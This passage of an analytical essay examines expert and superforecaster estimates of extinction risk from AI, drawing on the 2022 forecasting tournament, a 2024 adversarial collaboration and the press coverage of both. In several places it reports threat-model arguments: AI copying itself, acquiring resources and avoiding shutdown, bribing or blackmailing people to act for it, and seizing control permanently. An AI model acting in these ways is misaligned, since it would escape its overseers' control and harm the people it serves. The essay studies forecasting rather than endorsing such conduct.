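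The point about expertise is harder to assess, and it applies to both groups, since Alexander also doubted the experts' knowledge. One reader answered that a ten-year-old could follow the case for AI extinction, and that the participants had probably understood it and found it implausible. Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the view of another reader, who said he had been one of the superforecasters and had a doctorate in machine learning. He thought that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult even for all the world's governments acting together, that new technology takes decades to spread through an economy, and that there would be many competing AI systems instead of one.

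Alexander did lower his estimate, but only part of the way towards the tournament's figures. One reader thought this was about the right amount, and another thought he should have moved much further. A third, who had considered human-level AI possible but unlikely, was so surprised by how many experts expected it by 2100 that they raised their own estimate of an AI disaster about tenfold. Whether the tournament is reassuring depends a good deal on what the reader already believed.

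### What participants remembered

The fullest account by a participant is Peter McCluskey's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. McCluskey, who entered as a superforecaster, thought people were underrating AI. He felt he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

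McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly by asking participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions each and encouraging them to look at more. He would have dropped most of the 59 questions and argued about a few cruxes, questions whose answers would change what someone believes about AI risk. He suggests asking when AI would become dangerous if its goals differed from ours, and how suddenly it would pass from human to superhuman ability. The discussion brought little new after the first couple of weeks, and the website was so awkward that people often failed to make their forecasts visible to their teammates.

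Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey understood this suspicion, because anyone who had followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of overstatement. He was now claiming that the industry had suddenly switched to understatement, and he never got the doubters to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He guesses that different views of how powerful AI would become accounted for about half of the disagreement over its impact this century.

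He also worried about the payments for long-run questions. Rewarding people for matching other forecasters could encourage groupthink and discourage them from using evidence that is hard to put into words. But he thought the incentives were weak enough that people might have aimed for accuracy anyway. Any effect would have applied to both groups.

A single new idea could still change a forecast a great deal. McCluskey put the chance of extinction from natural causes at 0.01%, then raised it to 2% after somebody brought up alien invasion, which the organisers agreed to count as natural. Few other participants took the idea seriously, and those who did largely disagreed about how to estimate the risk.

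Other participants had similar complaints. One said the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had apparently counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one, that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another recalled forecasters who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A software engineer who had applied after reading about the tournament on Alexander's blog was surprised to get in and supposed that FRI had counted him as an expert. Another participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, described a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users who often took more than a week to reply.

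Some participants remembered the tournament more favorably. One recalled several highly detailed forecasts and plenty of discussion of AI that didn't change people's minds. An expert who commented on McCluskey's post said he had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions. Each of these people saw only a small part of the tournament, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to write about it. FRI reported the median, which a few absurd answers would barely change.

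Still, the accounts agree well enough to weaken the argument that the superforecasters had heard the experts' best case and rejected it. Many superforecasters read a hurried version by people who may not have known the subject well. The experts read the superforecasters' case under the same conditions, so the two groups' failure to persuade each other is poor evidence for either estimate.

### How small disagreements multiply

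One sceptic, whom McCluskey had persuaded that machines might one day understand cause and effect, gave an unusually clear explanation of how the two sides could end up so far apart. Replying to Alexander's essay, he listed twelve things he thought would have to happen before AI could wipe out humanity. For example, people would have to develop general and then superhuman AI, make great advances in robotics, and fail to monitor the system. Governments would have to be willing to hand over power, and the system would have to be able to kill everyone before anyone could respond.

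He observed that raising the chance given to each step from 70% to 90% is enough to raise the overall risk from about 1% to about 30%. Twelve steps at 70% multiply to 1.4%, and twelve at 90% multiply to 28%. By the same method, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the tournament corresponds to about 63% per step and the AI experts' 3% to about 75%, so two people could roughly agree about every step and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of about eight.

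The method is biased toward low totals, because every added step lowers the result. It also assumes that disaster requires all twelve steps, though the sceptic himself accepted that there could be some risk without a particular one. A worried forecaster would say that there are many routes to extinction and that a list describes only one. The calculation helps explain the gap between the two groups, but it can't show which group estimated each step better.

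### Did the question papers suggest an answer?

FRI gave participants background material with each question. The material on AI risk included seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, a range from 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. A forum user suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. On this theory, the experts were reluctant to stray far from 5%, while the superforecasters were better at ignoring it and noticed that most of the estimates came from a single community.

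Both groups had the same list, however, so anchoring explains the gap only if the experts were more susceptible to it, which is possible but untested. The list could even have lowered some forecasts. One participant, who had put extinction from AI at 22%, thought others didn't want to go above the estimates near 10% because they saw those as the most alarming opinion that was still respectable.

The format of the answers might matter more than the list, as it may have in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) survey of the public. A commenter on FRI's announcement imagined that asking for odds instead of percentages might cut the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. That would turn 0.38% and 3% into 0.00038% and 0.0003%, and the gap would nearly vanish. The commenter made up these reductions as an illustration, but they show that the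 format could affect both groups' estimates, and therefore the gap between them as well as the general level of risk.

### What "AI expert" meant

Several critics attacked the experts' estimate by describing them as AI safety researchers with an interest in raising the alarm. A forum user replied that FRI had recruited experts on AI, many of whom seemed to have thought about extinction no more than an ordinary AI researcher would, but was less sure a few days later. The high share of experts with links to effective altruism is some evidence for the critics' description, although that share covers experts in all fields, not only AI.

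McCluskey, who was worried about AI, saw little expertise in machine learning among the AI experts. A participant who was sceptical of the risk thought most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of the technology. The 3% may therefore represent neither the people who build AI systems nor those who study their dangers full time. A proper sample of either group might have given a higher or lower figure.

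One commenter under FRI's announcement suspected that the superforecasters and the experts differed in personality. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an academic, and about half the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the end of the world. The commenter suggested giving everyone a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.

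FRI found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which fits an explanation based on temperament. The two groups' agreement about asteroids and other natural dangers fits it less well. Speaking to Rodriguez and Harris, Karger left open both that the superforecasters may not know enough about the topic and that the experts may be biased towards thinking the risks are high.

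Eighty-eight superforecasters and 71 experts of all kinds answered the question about extinction from AI. McCluskey thought this imbalance created mild peer pressure against the experts' position, which would have lowered their figure. He also found the superforecasters more practised at turning general knowledge into probabilities, though their greater persuasiveness doesn't necessarily mean they were right.

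### What reached news readers

News readers learned about the superforecasters' record, the doubt about whether it applies to AI, and the experts' refusal to change their minds. But Digital Watch's summary, Luckbox's opening and Built In's excerpt don't mention the thin discussion, the list of earlier estimates or the way FRI chose its experts. The longer articles by Matthews and The Economist had more room for such points.

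Explaining what "AI expert" meant would have taken only a sentence and been more useful to readers than explaining anchoring or the trouble with the website, which would have taken a lot of space. Without that sentence, many readers would naturally take 3% to be the opinion of the people building AI. It actually came from fewer than 30 volunteers, and if McCluskey's team was typical, few of them knew much about machine learning.

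## The 2024 follow-up study and its coverage as an unsolved disagreement

Alexander and McCluskey complained in July 2023 that the tournament had spread its participants too thinly to argue properly about AI. By then the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had run a second study, on AI alone. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. FRI published the report in March 2024, and Vox covered it the same month.

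The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either extinction or a collapse without recovery, in which the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

### Two groups chosen to disagree

FRI recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed FRI's staff or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people who would put the risk above 10%. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject well.

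The threshold for the concerned group was harder to meet than the one for the sceptics. At least half of the tournament's superforecasters had given estimates low enough to count as sceptics, while a typical AI expert's estimate of 3% would have been far too low for the concerned group. FRI was therefore comparing superforecasters who were somewhat less worried than average with experts who were much more worried than average. A reader who compares the new figures with the old ones could easily conclude that experts had become far more alarmed, when FRI had picked different experts.

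FRI paid participants for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Part of the difference comes from extra work that FRI gave the sceptics, which included reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks, all participants had a video call with an opponent to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

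By the end of the project, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the project, about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting a sixth increase that only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

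Some members of the two camps were closer together than the medians suggest. The most worried sceptic finished with an estimate of 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group with 2.4%.

### How little the best question would settle

FRI hoped to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides together. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened. FRI used those two answers and each person's current risk estimate to calculate what that person's estimate should be after a "no".

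The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI scored this question for all 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. It illustrated the result with the median pair, who are called Blake and Yael in the report, both aliases.

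| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To estimate the expected gap between Blake and Yael in 2030, FRI combined their two probabilities of a "yes" into one of about 22%. The gap would be 30.3 points after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no", which gives a weighted average of about 21.7, one point less than the current 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found that it shrank by 5.35%, and applied that percentage to 22.7.

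Alarming test results would drive this pair further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer only if the testers found nothing and Yael became less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave alarming results only a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant gave them 25%.

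The calculation doesn't show that the next few years hardly matter to the dispute. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that possibility alone would make their current estimate higher than 0.1%. In the comments and summary under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the researchers make the related point that two people who both expected one question to settle most of their disagreement would already disagree less. FRI also asked about each question separately, so nobody knows what the participants would think if ten surprising things happened together.

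The result also varies a good deal between pairs of sceptics and concerned participants. For one pair other than the middle one, the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement.

People may be bad at predicting their own reactions. FRI asked the concerned group what they would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When they had about ten minutes to answer, their median estimate of catastrophe was 37%, well above their original estimate. When FRI asked again and told them to spend about an hour on the question, the median fell to 17%, below their original estimate. They also often said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet some of them lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers were paying attention.

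Each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would drop from 25% to 6% if three out of five named researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, halved their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. One sceptic said that if these researchers couldn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later.

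### What separated the two groups

As in the tournament, both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

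The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Self-driving cars had shown how hard the last few per cent of a task can be, and some important jobs might need humans long after AI could do the rest. Machines might also take much longer to master physical work than mental work, and an AI without robots would struggle to take control of factories or land. The concerned group answered that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, and that once AI matched human researchers it would speed up its own development.

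The two groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Sceptics thought goals requiring everyone's death were a small part of a very large set of possible goals. Concerned participants thought almost any ambitious goal would give an AI reasons to take resources that humans need.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the dispute stems from broader disagreements than those about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would be gone within a lifetime. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, given that many large mammals died out when humans arrived.

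Sceptics and some of the concerned group calculated the risk by taking different outcomes as the default, though neither method contains a mistake. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, as one sceptic had done with twelve steps in reply to Alexander's essay. Some of the concerned group listed the things that would have to go *right* for humanity to survive. As an illustration, if survival depends on five independent safeguards, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is 41%.

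The evidence for this deeper disagreement is weaker than the evidence on timing. It comes from reading the participants' discussions, and Karger says the disagreement is much harder to study with data. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that trusting long theoretical arguments isn't a worldview unless people do it on other subjects too. If the concerned group trusts such arguments only about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it likes. Another person suggested, more generously, that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it step by step, while people who expect no break can point to history. The institute didn't test the participants on another subject, so its study can't show which explanation is right.

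The researchers were more confident that the groups understood each other. In a final survey, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the answers mostly matched. But another commenter noticed that the concerned group listed the argument that survival requires many things to go right, while the sceptics left it out when listing the concerned group's arguments. That omission is awkward if the main disagreement is about which outcome needs explaining, and it fits the report's cautious claim of only "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding as the cause.

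### Dylan Matthews in Vox

Matthews's (2024) Vox article of 13 March is a clear example of the *puzzle* reading. He opens by admitting that he has written a lot about whether AI could kill everyone and still doesn't know what he believes. He writes that people who understand the technology deeply are on both sides, and he can't tell which are right. He then presents FRI's study as an attempt to find out.

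He reports the hours each group spent, the small shifts in their medians and the METR question, and uses them to rule out explanations for the disagreement. He reasons that if the groups had disagreed because they lacked information or had never heard the other side's arguments, eight weeks of both should have moved them more. He then rules out differing expectations about the next few years, since the best question would close so little of the gap. That leaves disagreement about the longer-term future and about who carries the burden of proof, which he finds the most interesting part.

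Matthews says most people outside the field would probably find extinction the more extraordinary claim. But he gives more space to helping readers understand the other view, comparing superhuman AI to the arrival of an alien species and recalling what *Homo sapiens* did to the Neanderthals. He ends that passage with a concerned participant's remark that few of the possible futures leave humans alive. A reader might expect from that passage alone that he sides with the worried group.

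Matthews calls the result discouraging, because events can settle a disagreement about the next few years but not one about basic assumptions. He recalls an interview with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who believed that philosophy makes progress by learning why its questions are hard. Similarly, Matthews says the study left him no surer how worried to be, but better able to understand why it is difficult to know. The explanation in the middle of the article keeps this from becoming the *nobody knows* reading, and he never tells readers to disregard the two estimates.

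Matthews's account of who took part is much weaker. He says that FRI had earlier asked experts and superforecasters about AI, found that they disagreed, and then had "the two groups" talk to each other. Readers would think these were the same groups, or at least typical members of them. He doesn't mention that FRI had picked people for their opposing views, that the funder's staff had suggested some of the concerned participants, or that only 22 people took part. He also treats "skeptics" and "superforecasters" as the same group, though two of the sceptics were domain experts.

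The 20% figure is the median of eleven people whom FRI chose because it expected them to say more than 10%. Because of the article's omissions, readers may mistake the figure for the opinion of AI experts in general after careful discussion.

Matthews's account also has smaller problems. He describes 22.7 points as the average gap between paired opponents, but it is the gap between Blake and Yael. He writes that the sceptics expected human-level AI to take longer, which is broadly what they argued, but he leaves out that they gave a 90% chance of something close to it by 2100. He also leaves out the two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years, which were much closer together.

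He also calls the sceptics "optimists", a word that suits them badly. They gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in human wellbeing by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%, though the difference may mean little because the concerned group thought extinction might come first.

In a later Vox article, Matthews again asked how someone who knows less than the specialists can work out which of them is right.

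### The 80,000 Hours interview

Karger explained the study at length in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, published in September 2024. He was one of the researchers, so the interview isn't independent reporting, but he supplied much of what Vox had left out. He said where each group had come from, that Open Philanthropy had paid for the project and recommended participants, and that choosing people who disagreed strongly had "accentuated" the gap.

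He considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. He thought poor engagement and different short-term expectations explained it poorly, but saw significant evidence for different long-term expectations and different worldviews. He was most disappointed about the short-term questions, because good ones would have given both sides something to wait for. He asked critics who said that participants needed more time how much would be enough. Participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 would have made them agree.

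That is a fair challenge to the critics, though it doesn't show that more time would have failed. Karger was also more definite than the written report. He said he thought the first explanation could be rejected, but that readers might disagree after looking at the arguments.

He suggested looking for differences in worldview outside AI by asking people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If those who worry about AI also think the Cold War nearly ended in disaster, the dispute may be partly about how fragile the world is. FRI had not yet asked this question.

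Luisa Rodriguez, the host, was most struck by the forecasts for the next thousand years. She had assumed that sceptics expected people to handle AI well, but concluded that they mainly expected things to go wrong later. She called this terrible news because she would much rather the sceptics saw no danger and were right. Her reaction frames the study as being about timing, with more agreement in it than Matthews found. Like Vox, the podcast explained why the two sides were stuck, but it also explained what they shared.

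80,000 Hours published highlights above the transcript that read more like a short article on why the groups disagree. One is headed "Learning more doesn't resolve disagreements about AI risks", a stronger claim than any in the report. The highlights leave out how FRI recruited the participants and repeat Karger's mix-up of the 2022 figures for AI and for all causes without correcting it. Someone who read only the highlights would still learn the main finding, that the sceptics worry about a later period, but would have little idea why the concerned group's figure was so high.

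### Did choosing opponents decide the result?

One objection, raised soon after publication in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, was that people chosen because they disagree strongly may be the least likely to change their minds. A superforecaster who had taken part in the 2022 tournament argued that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and still find it weak, its supporters should worry. A participant in the new study replied that failing to convince superforecasters picked for their scepticism is quite different from failing to convince ones picked at random.

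One of the two domain experts among the sceptics then said he had some sympathy with the first commenter, because the sceptics could have started with low estimates out of ignorance and raised them by a few points once they learned more. He thought it was informative that they hadn't. The superforecaster added that the 2022 group, which FRI hadn't selected for its views on AI, had barely changed its estimates either.

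The recruitment rules partly support each side. They explain almost all of the gap, since FRI set out to find some people with forecasts below 1% and others above 10%, but they don't explain as well why the forecasts changed so little, because the sceptics' limit was loose enough to admit most superforecasters. However, FRI also wanted sceptics who had already written good explanations of their forecasts, and such people have usually met the main arguments before and rejected them. Undecided people might have changed their forecasts more in eight weeks. The study had no such group, so it can't show that debate about AI risk is generally useless.

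### What the sceptics were worried about

The other common mistake is to read 0.12% as a dismissal. Several sceptics objected to being seen as dismissive. Blake put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because he thought it described him too, and another said that a 1% risk was high. A third saw no policy difference between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high". The superforecaster in the comment thread thought the worried side's arguments had failed to persuade, but said that calling superforecasters "unpersuaded" was a little misleading, because the risk they did accept was enough to justify action.

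The same people gave higher numbers when FRI asked about less extreme disasters, which is better evidence than remarks like these, since remarks are easy to make. The last four rows of the table cover a list of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
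| Existential catastrophe by 2100, end of study | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any listed bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any listed bad outcome, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any listed bad outcome, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any listed bad outcome in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30% because each figure is a separate median.)

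The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, 32 times for the death of most of humanity, and less than five times for at least one of the listed outcomes happening before 2100. A reporter who cited the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe to show that they thought AI was safe would be ignoring the 7.6% chance they gave to at least one of those terrible outcomes this century.

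The thousand-year figures need more caution because nobody has a forecasting record over even a tenth of that time. The list of outcomes also includes both widespread misery and the death of everyone, so two people could both say 30% and fear very different things. The groups remained far apart on extinction itself. The concerned group's median probability of AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

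Rodriguez's conclusion that the sceptics only expect trouble later is therefore too simple. The sceptics also expected people to deal with the danger. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, because of cost, a collective decision or some other obstacle, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Many sceptics also expected researchers to find ways of controlling AI.

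Another complaint was that FRI's definition of catastrophe, like the tournament's definition of extinction, left out a permanent AI takeover that many people survive. One commenter therefore thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential danger he expected from AI. One of the researchers replied that they had tried to write a broader definition but couldn't find a workable way to decide whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Their advisers who were concerned about AI risk had thought the narrower version would cover enough.

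The researcher pointed to the question about the death of 60% of humanity, on which the groups were still far apart. Their disagreement was therefore not only about whether a few people would survive. This doesn't address the commenter's point, because a takeover without mass killing would not count under that question either. FRI's question about AI replacing humans as the main force in the world comes closest to covering such a takeover, but it would also count a future in which people happily chose to hand over control.

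## The argument that nobody can know the probability, from 2024

Luckbox had leaned towards the *nobody knows* reading without giving much of an argument for it. In late July 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor gave one in a blog essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using extinction forecasts, but not to academics making them or companies using them. They argue that if a government wants to restrict the open release of AI models, for example, it owes the people who lose out a reason they can examine, and that a probability is such a reason only if the forecaster can explain where it came from.

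Their main evidence is the 2022 tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind so far. They look at the spread of answers as well as the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The corresponding figures for superforecasters were 1% and a number too close to zero to read off the graph. The estimates of an expert at the high end and a superforecaster at the low end therefore differ by a factor of at least 100.

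Comparing the top of one group with the bottom of the other necessarily gives a bigger gap than the eightfold one between the medians, though individual answers ranged even more widely. The groups also overlapped, with at least a quarter of the AI experts less worried than the typical superforecaster.

### No comparable events and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by pointing to a good record of personal judgment. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

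To estimate a probability by counting past cases, a forecaster has to choose a reference class. An insurer uses accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder in politics. Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could be compared with failed negotiations, with countries leaving international agreements or with forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can learn from these comparisons whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. Estimates also vary widely with the comparison chosen. One researcher who worked through several got starting estimates for extinction by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000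 to one in six.

When a danger is physical, theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No such model exists for technological progress or government behaviour. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament forecasters' written reasons, they found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

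In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) replies that many of the most serious dangers have no clear reference class, and that people have to judge them anyway. Hickman works for the forecasting website Metaculus and used to work for FRI, so she is defending her own profession. One of her examples is nuclear escalation, for which the only precedents are a single wartime use and a handful of close calls. Another is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question on it on 11 December 2021, and four days later its users' combined estimate was 34%. The estimate reached 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

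The invasion forecast reflects well on forecasting, but it doesn't help much with AI extinction. The forecasters followed events week by week, could compare them with many earlier invasions, and learned the outcome within three months.

### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. Superforecasters have such a record, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it carries over to extinction risk. An excellent record of predicting elections, for example, would not be a good reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year.

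Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual scoring rules can't detect mistakes about rare events. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They say each must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of getting the better score under the logarithmic rule. Under the Brier score, the squared-distance rule used in Tetlock's contests, the number is a trillion. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

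The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave that outcome 99% scores −0.01, and one who gave it 1% scores −4.6. F and G differ only on the one question in a hundred where the true probability is below 1%. F scores better on those questions by an average of 0.0025 points, or 0.000025 points per question over the whole set. Luck typically changes a forecaster's score on a single question by about 0.5 points, which is 20,000 times F's average advantage over the whole set.

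Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is too low for their example because they worked out only how the number grows as G's floor gets lower, and left out the constants. With the constants included, the number under the logarithmic score is 1.645² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.000025², or about two billion. The 1.645 comes from the 95% requirement, and 0.25 is the variance of each forecaster's score.

But they also assumed that F and G answer *different* questions, which makes the task much harder than necessary. Contests usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, so most of the luck cancels out and the number falls to about 140,000. A simpler calculation that treats the luck as symmetrical gives 110,000.

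| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor's figure | Different questions, with constants | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 100 million | About 2 billion | About 140,000 |
| Brier | About 1 trillion | About 2 trillion | About 100,000 |

No person will answer 140,000 questions, and the tournament had 59. But only about 1,400 of the 140,000 matter to the comparison, those with a true probability below 1%. About seven of those events would happen, while G's forecasts imply 14. A contest made up entirely of rare events could distinguish seven from 14 with 1,400 questions.

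Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because if 1% were correct, this would happen only about one time in twenty. The tournament's medians are far enough apart for a similar test to distinguish them. Suppose superforecasters gave 0.38% to each of 200 unrelated events and AI experts gave 3%. The superforecasters would expect fewer than one event to happen and the experts would expect six, so the results would usually show which group was closer.

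The claim that overestimates are undetectable is therefore too strong. But those 200 events would have to be things like bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and a group that judged them well might still be wrong about AI. The case against trusting anyone's record depends much more on the lack of a reference class than on the arithmetic of rare events.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers can at least learn how to ask about small probabilities by using questions with known answers, such as the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge. Pavel Atanasov, an FRI collaborator, was running such an experiment in 2024. In the forecasts collected so far, from a few hundred people, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others.

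### The same people, asked for odds

In FRI's survey of the public, which covered 912 college graduates, the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When FRI first asked for percentages, the median probability of extinction was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. When a follow-up asked people to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance, the medians fell to 1 in 30 million from AI and 1 in 15 million from any cause. The follow-up question appeared next to a list of examples that included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

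FRI switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, but people often attribute the difference in answers to the odds alone. A forum user suggested separating the two effects by showing one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds. Until somebody does that, the share due to the odds is unknown. The second set of answers also isn't obviously better than the first. Karger thinks the people who picked the rarest event on the list may have been badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

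The tournament's median estimates are 0.38%, or about 1 in 263, for superforecasters and about 1 in 33 for AI experts. Superforecasters who looked at FRI's list would see that 0.38% makes extinction from AI more than a thousand times as likely as dying from lightning, and some might then reconsider their estimates while others kept them.

Both medians may be too high. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI writes that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks them to think about one, and then give it too much weight. The tournament asked people to think about extinction for months. Wording also affects experts' answers. The survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two forms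 are logically equivalent, but they produced different forecasts.

On the other hand, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. At least half of them were evidently willing to type a very small percentage when they meant one, so their estimates seem unlikely to collapse as the public's did. The experts' 0.02% for 2030 is weaker evidence that the same is true of them. The survey is good evidence that the public's 2% meant very little. It is weaker evidence against 0.38% and 3%, but it still makes it unwise to base a policy on the exact value of either.

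### Unknowable and also too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the published estimates are probably inflated. They share the forum users' suspicion that career choice skews experts' estimates, and add that stating a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

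They also blame the logarithmic score for high estimates. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure should choose a number towards the top of their range. This can't explain much about the tournament, where participants earned nothing for their own long-run beliefs. The higher number also isn't necessarily a distortion. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should say about 1%, because that is the average and the right figure to use in a decision.

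Other pressures could make estimates too low. One is the lenient scoring of rare events in Tetlock's contests. Another is that forecasters who ignore disasters score better in years without one. If the world has a 2% chance of a great pandemic each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, and during those years people who always say 0% will have a better record than people who correctly say 2%.

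Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are also reasons estimates could be too low, but they find these less persuasive and set them aside. They say the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom, and those people rely on high estimates. This political principle is coherent, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. They also write that if anyone's estimates deserve some trust, the superforecasters' do, but that even these may be vast overestimates.

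The essay therefore combines the claim that nobody knows the probability with much of the argument that the risk is overblown. A reader pointed out the tension in a comment, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger if the forecasts are so unreliable.

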